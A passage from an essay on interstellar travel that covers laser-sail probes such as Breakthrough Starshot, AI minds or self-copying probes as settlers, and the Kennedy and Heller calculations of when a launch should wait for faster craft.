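| Stross's capsule | 2 tonnes | 10% | 250,000 |
| Vinge's soda can | about 0.4 kg | 10% | 50 |
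| Breakthrough Starshot probe | 1 gram | 20% | 0.5 |

Moore's law does help here. Smaller transistors did not improve engines, but they made cameras, computers and radios so light that a useful probe might weigh very little.

In *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), Philip Lubin, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposed using a large array of lasers on or near the Earth to push a thin reflective sail carrying a probe made like a computer chip. Lubin noted that the power of fibre lasers had doubled about every 20 months for 25 years, which he compared to Moore's law. No other part of interstellar propulsion has improved at a rate so close to that of chips. But the array would need about 100 gigawatts, or 100 million one-kilowatt lasers working in step, so most of the remaining work is in building and powering them.

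Light is also an inefficient way to push things. When a slow sail reflects light, the light keeps nearly all its energy. On average, the share of the energy that goes into the sail is roughly the sail's final speed divided by the speed of light. A one-gram craft therefore needs close to 3 gigawatt-hours of laser light to gain the 0.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy it has at 20 percent of light speed. A 100-gigawatt array would deliver that light in under two minutes.

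In 2016, the investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, a project based on this idea, and promised $100 million for research. Its probes would have reached the nearest stars in a little over 20 years. The journalist Sarah Scoles reported in 2025 that the project had quietly stopped after spending only a small part of the money. Nobody has built the laser array or tested a sail at anything like the planned speed.

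Starshot's probes also had no way to stop, so they could have visited another star system but not settled it. At 20 percent of light speed, they would have covered the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 42 minutes. Stross doubted that anything much lighter than a tonne could send a signal home without a breakthrough in communications, and Starshot ended before anyone had shown that a lighter probe could.

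Vinge's soda can would need to carry a mind as well as a camera. A memory card that weighs less than a gram can already store a terabyte, enough for the parameters of a large language model. Running the model is harder because it takes one or more AI chips that each use hundreds of watts or more, and a probe between the stars gets too little sunlight to power them. The model could stay switched off on the way, which would also make the trip seem short, but it would need power and equipment when it arrived.

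Stross deliberately left such travellers out of his essay, although he had written about them in his novel *Accelerando*. When Nick Beckstead, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed him about space colonisation, Stross said he saw no insurmountable obstacle to settling other stars with advanced AI or uploaded minds, but he remained very sceptical that biological humans could do it. At the time he also considered it unsettled whether advanced AI was possible, a position that is much harder to defend in 2026.

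Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge were mainly talking about machines, so Stross's essay, though a strong objection to putting people on starships, barely applies to their version of the argument. The main obstacle for machines is reproducing an industrial base. Stross told Beckstead that modern industrial civilisation probably needs at least a billion people to run it. A probe that settles another star would have to replace those people with equipment that can mine, refine and manufacture everything, including more of itself.

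If engineers could build such self-copying probes, and each probe made two copies, 37 generations would produce more probes than the Milky Way has stars. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy they could still reach. They assumed that machines had already taken apart Mercury to build solar collectors. By this calculation, energy would not stop a civilisation with self-copying machines, but nobody has yet made a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. Distance would still slow the expansion, because crossing the galaxy at a tenth of light speed takes about a million years.

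### When to leave

Suppose that spacecraft do keep getting faster. A crew that leaves today might then arrive to find that people who left later have overtaken them, as in A. E. van Vogt's story *Far Centaurus* (1944). Andrew Kennedy asked in 2006 how long travellers should wait. If the trip would take τ₀ years today and speeds double every h years, a crew that waits t years arrives after a total of

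t + τ₀ · 2^(−t/h)

years. Waiting another year always costs one year, but it shortens the trip by less and less as the trip itself gets shorter. The total is smallest when the remaining trip takes h/ln 2 years, about 1.44 times the doubling time. Anyone who can already get there faster than that should leave at once. Astronomers at the University of Arizona had applied the same reasoning to computers in 1999. With speeds doubling every 18 months, they found, a calculation that would take more than 26 months finishes sooner if the researchers first wait and buy a faster machine.

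Kennedy assumed that speeds would rise by 1.4 percent a year, and found that the earliest possible arrival at Barnard's Star, six light years away, would be in 712 years. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) argued that the historical rate was much higher. Speeds rose by 4.7 percent a year, doubling every 15 years, between a steam locomotive in 1804 (about one metre per second) and the Voyager 1 probe in 2015 (17 kilometres per second). At that rate, travellers should wait for faster craft only if the trip would take more than about 22 years.

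The best time to leave depends heavily on the choice of rate. At Voyager 1's speed, a trip to Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima, takes about 76,000 years. The best plan is to wait about 177 years and arrive 198 years from now at Heller's rate, or to wait about 500 years and arrive 570 years from now at Kennedy's. The engineer Greg Matloff told Centauri Dreams that solar sails without lasers could make the journey in about a thousand years. A sail launched now would therefore arrive later than the spacecraft in either plan.

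Speeds cannot keep doubling near the speed of light, so Heller modeled growth in the kinetic energy people can give a probe instead of growth in its speed. Near light speed, extra energy adds less and less speed. This changes little for nearby stars. If a probe could reach Alpha Centauri in 100 years today, its launch should wait 32.8 years instead of 33.1. Waiting stops being worthwhile at 19.6 percent of the speed of light, almost exactly the speed Starshot planned. For stars up to about 17 light years away, waiting up to 25 years longer and leaving at up to 57 percent of light speed would be worthwhile.

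Heller does not claim that the historical trend will continue, and the record since 1980 gives good reason to doubt it. He dates Voyager 1's speed to 2015, but the probe left Earth in 1977 and got its last large push from Saturn's gravity in 1980. No later probe has left the solar system faster, so growth in the speed that matters for reaching other stars stopped more than four decades ago, much as it did for airliners. If that speed had kept doubling every 15 years since 1980, a probe could now leave at about 140 kilometres per second. NASA's Parker Solar Probe has moved faster than that, but only by falling towards the Sun.

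The wait calculation also assumes that engines improve while everyone waits. The Arizona astronomers could safely assume that computers would improve, because millions of other customers were paying for faster ones, but starships have no other buyers. If propulsion improves as launch costs have, through building and flying more ships, a civilisation that waits for a faster ship may never get one.
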